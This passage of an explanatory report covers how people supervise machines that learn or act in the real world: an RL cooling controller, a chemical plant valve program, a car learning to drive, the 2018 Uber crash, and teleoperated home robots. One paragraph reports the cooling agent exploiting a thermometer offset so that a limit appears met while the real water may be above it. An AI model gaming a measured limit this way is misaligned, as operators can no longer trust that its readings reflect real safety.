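The agent could take control only after an operator flipped a switch. Either the research team or Trane, the company that managed the buildings' control systems, could turn the agent off. Control also automatically returned to the old rule-based controller if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action.

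Supplying the prior knowledge took a lot of work. The buildings' managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the agent with no allowed actions. Others prohibited actions that the old controller took routinely.

Records of past operation were also less useful than the team expected. The old controller nearly always chose the same settings, so networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use from other conditions and not from the agent's actions. The team noticed this by checking the networks' predictions against facts that cooling engineers already knew, such as that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They ended up training the agent only on data from its own time in control, although they had about ten times as much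 from the old controller.

The chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, but the agent's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules to set how many chillers ran.

Each trial lasted three months, and the agent and the old controller ran the cooling on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The agent used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the other building. It stayed within the 24 limits about as often as the old controller did, and both sometimes broke them.

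That result is useful to a building's owner because the agent explored for three months and stayed within the limits about as well as the system it replaced. But slightly warm water in a cooling system is a mild violation, and the result may not apply to machines that a single mistake can break. Luo and colleagues don't report how often control went back to the old controller, and their trials were too short to measure how much each precaution contributed.

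The agent also relied on the sensors being accurate. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the main water supply, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. This saved energy, but if the main thermometer was the faulty one, the water was above the limit.

### A chemical plant in Japan

The control-systems company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a reinforcement learning program that runs part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in a distillation column at a steady level and to use as much waste heat as possible.

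Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describe how the two companies introduced the program:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the program learned there by trial and error.
2. The engineers checked its decisions against past records and live data. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving, they trained it again.
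3. For six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The program then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms stayed on, as did its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. Operators could switch the program off and return to conventional control.

The six months of review probably cost less than most human supervision, because the operators were already adjusting those valves all day.

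In early 2022 the program ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. During a field test of almost a year, it used 40% less steam than manual control, and Yokogawa (2023) states that the companies observed no problems. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years without any problem caused by the model.

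All of this comes from companies with a stake in the project. Yokogawa sells the technology and sponsored Control Global's article. According to an interview with plant staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators phoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the program, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. It kept running, so the companies counted no takeovers in their results, which don't mention the calls. Staff now describe the program's reliability as 100%. They may be right, but people who believe that are likely to be slower to notice a fault.

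The four years are mostly evidence about a finished policy, because the program made its early mistakes in the simulator. The same model stayed in use through plant maintenance, although engineers replaced it with an improved version in April 2022. This is a good example of a simulator protecting real equipment. It probably helped that the process is slow and that engineers had the plant's design and years of data.

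### A car that learned on a private road

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a real car by trial and error to stay in its lane on 250 metres of private road. The car was a two-seat electric Renault weighing 500 kg. The agent used images from one camera to choose a steering angle and a speed. Its reward was the car's forward speed until the safety driver took control, so the total reward for an attempt was roughly the distance the car covered without help.

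The driver took over when the car left its lane and could no longer recover. An attempt ended if the driver braked, steered, used the throttle or pressed an emergency button, or if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The driver then steered the car back to the middle of the road while the computer updated the policy. The agent learned from these takeovers that it had failed, but unlike HG-DAgger, it didn't copy the driver's corrections.

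| Policy | Attempts in training | Distance in training | Training time | Takeovers in a 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random driving | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from camera images | 35 | 299 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

These are the best results for each kind of policy. In the fastest run, the car averaged only 18 metres per attempt, so the driver had to intervene every few seconds.

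The agent began with a random policy, but Kendall and colleagues had used a simulator to choose the learning program's settings. In the simulator, they found that ending attempts early gave a better policy, which suits a cautious safety driver. They also had to adjust the random noise the agent used to explore. Stronger noise exposed the agent to more situations, but the driver could anticipate the car more easily when the noise was weaker and quickly returned to normal.

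The driver could also erase an attempt that ended for some other reason, such as another car needing the road. This is a simple way to stop an agent from learning the wrong lesson from a takeover.

Kendall and colleagues don't report any damage figures. The low speed probably protected the car as much as the driver did. A car braking at 5 m/s² stops within 80 centimetres from 10 km/h but needs about 40 metres from 45 mph. Kendall and colleagues also point out that takeovers become rare as the agent improves, which leaves it with less to learn from.

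### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the car's software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The car was not learning on the road, but one that did would depend on the same kind of supervision, and the crash shows how that supervision can fail.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the collision. The times below come from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

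| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency and holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
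| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software had more than 100 metres to stop. But its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept switching between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each switch discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movements, so the software couldn't predict their path. A built-in rule also kept the software from braking hard if preventing a collision would take more braking than the design allowed, which left the emergency to the operator.

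The operator had looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that a personal phone had distracted the operator, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

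Uber had also removed a safeguard. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and was travelling at less than 10 mph on impact in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that an ordinary built-in safeguard could have saved the pedestrian's life when human supervision failed. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during its tests.

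In the 18 months before, Uber had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its software driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalized it. In the remaining two, the test car hit something. In one of those, the operator took control, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car.

### Robots in people's homes

Several companies now offer household robots that rely on remote operators. Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean selected homes in San Francisco in July 2026, for $30 an hour. Its chief executive told ABC News that a person operates the robot from a central location with the help of AI, because AI cannot yet fully control a humanoid (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). The operator decides when to let the robot act alone and when to take over (Maxam, *San Francisco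 residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026). The company adds video from the visits to its training data, according to The Gadgeteer (2026).

This supervision is expensive. Tau usually sends two robots, with a person operating each. If the $30 covers both, it leaves at most $15 an hour for each operator's wages, before paying for the robots and the minivan. The company may be willing to lose money on visits in return for the recordings.

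Customers do some of the supervising too. Tau requires an adult to stay at home for the whole visit, PYMNTS reports in *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Its robots also don't use ladders or handle medication, cash or biohazards, and these simple rules help them avoid some of the most expensive mistakes.

The robotics company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that it has a soft body and moves slowly, which should limit the harm from a clumsy movement. According to its *NEO* page, 1X offers to have its own staff remotely supervise the robot on tasks it doesn't know, to get the job done and help it learn. In 2026 OODA Loop reported that 1X had not specified which tasks would still need this help at launch.

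In these accounts, the robots seem to learn mainly from recordings of human control rather than by trying random actions in a customer's kitchen. Some companies collect the recordings elsewhere. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot to pour a cup of coffee over and over.

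Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service, promises to replace anything its robot damages, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. That promise gives the company a reason to prevent damage, and if it published its replacement costs, they would be a useful record of the damage. None of these accounts includes the number of things the robots have broken.

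The only itemized list of damage comes from a lawsuit. *Allegedly trashing Airbnbs to test robots puts startup in legal trouble* describes a claim in San Francisco Superior Court over a rented home. The alleged damage includes marks on the paint and floors, bent dishwasher racks, scratched furniture and water marks on an heirloom table. The list alone can't show whether a robot caused the damage or was learning at the time.

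### Accidents and near misses that nobody counts

A long record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A controller that caused one serious accident every ten years on average would have a 67% chance of running for its first four years without one. If ten plants installed this controller and only those with no accidents issued press releases, after four years the public would probably read about six or seven successes and no accidents.

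Near misses are more common than accidents, so they could reveal a problem much sooner. The published results don't show whether the operators' phone calls in Yokkaichi were near misses or false alarms. Uber collected some of this information by letting its operators mark a takeover as "critical" on a tablet. But the NTSB's tally of 37 events doesn't include any takeovers that prevented a crash.

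Home robots may be further behind. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems for learning from failures. iMerit has an interest in selling such systems, but the lack of published damage figures is consistent with his claim.

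Insurance claims would be a more independent source and would record the losses in money. Singh (2026), in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, explains that under the European Union's revised product liability rules, a manufacturer can be liable even for a defect that a robot learned after it was sold, and injured people don't have to prove negligence. An analysis for the European Parliament also called for compulsory insurance for operators. However, Singh gives no figures for claims, and none of the other accounts cites insurance data that separates machines that were still learning from finished ones, which would be needed to show how much damage learning causes.

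Luo and colleagues compared a protected learning agent with an older controller, and Yokogawa compared its program with manual control. Nobody ran the same agent without safeguards, because of the risk of damage. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash comes closest to isolating the effect of a single safeguard, but it covers only one event. Companies that already log takeovers and blocked actions could replay them in simulation to estimate which would have ended in damage and what the repairs would have cost.
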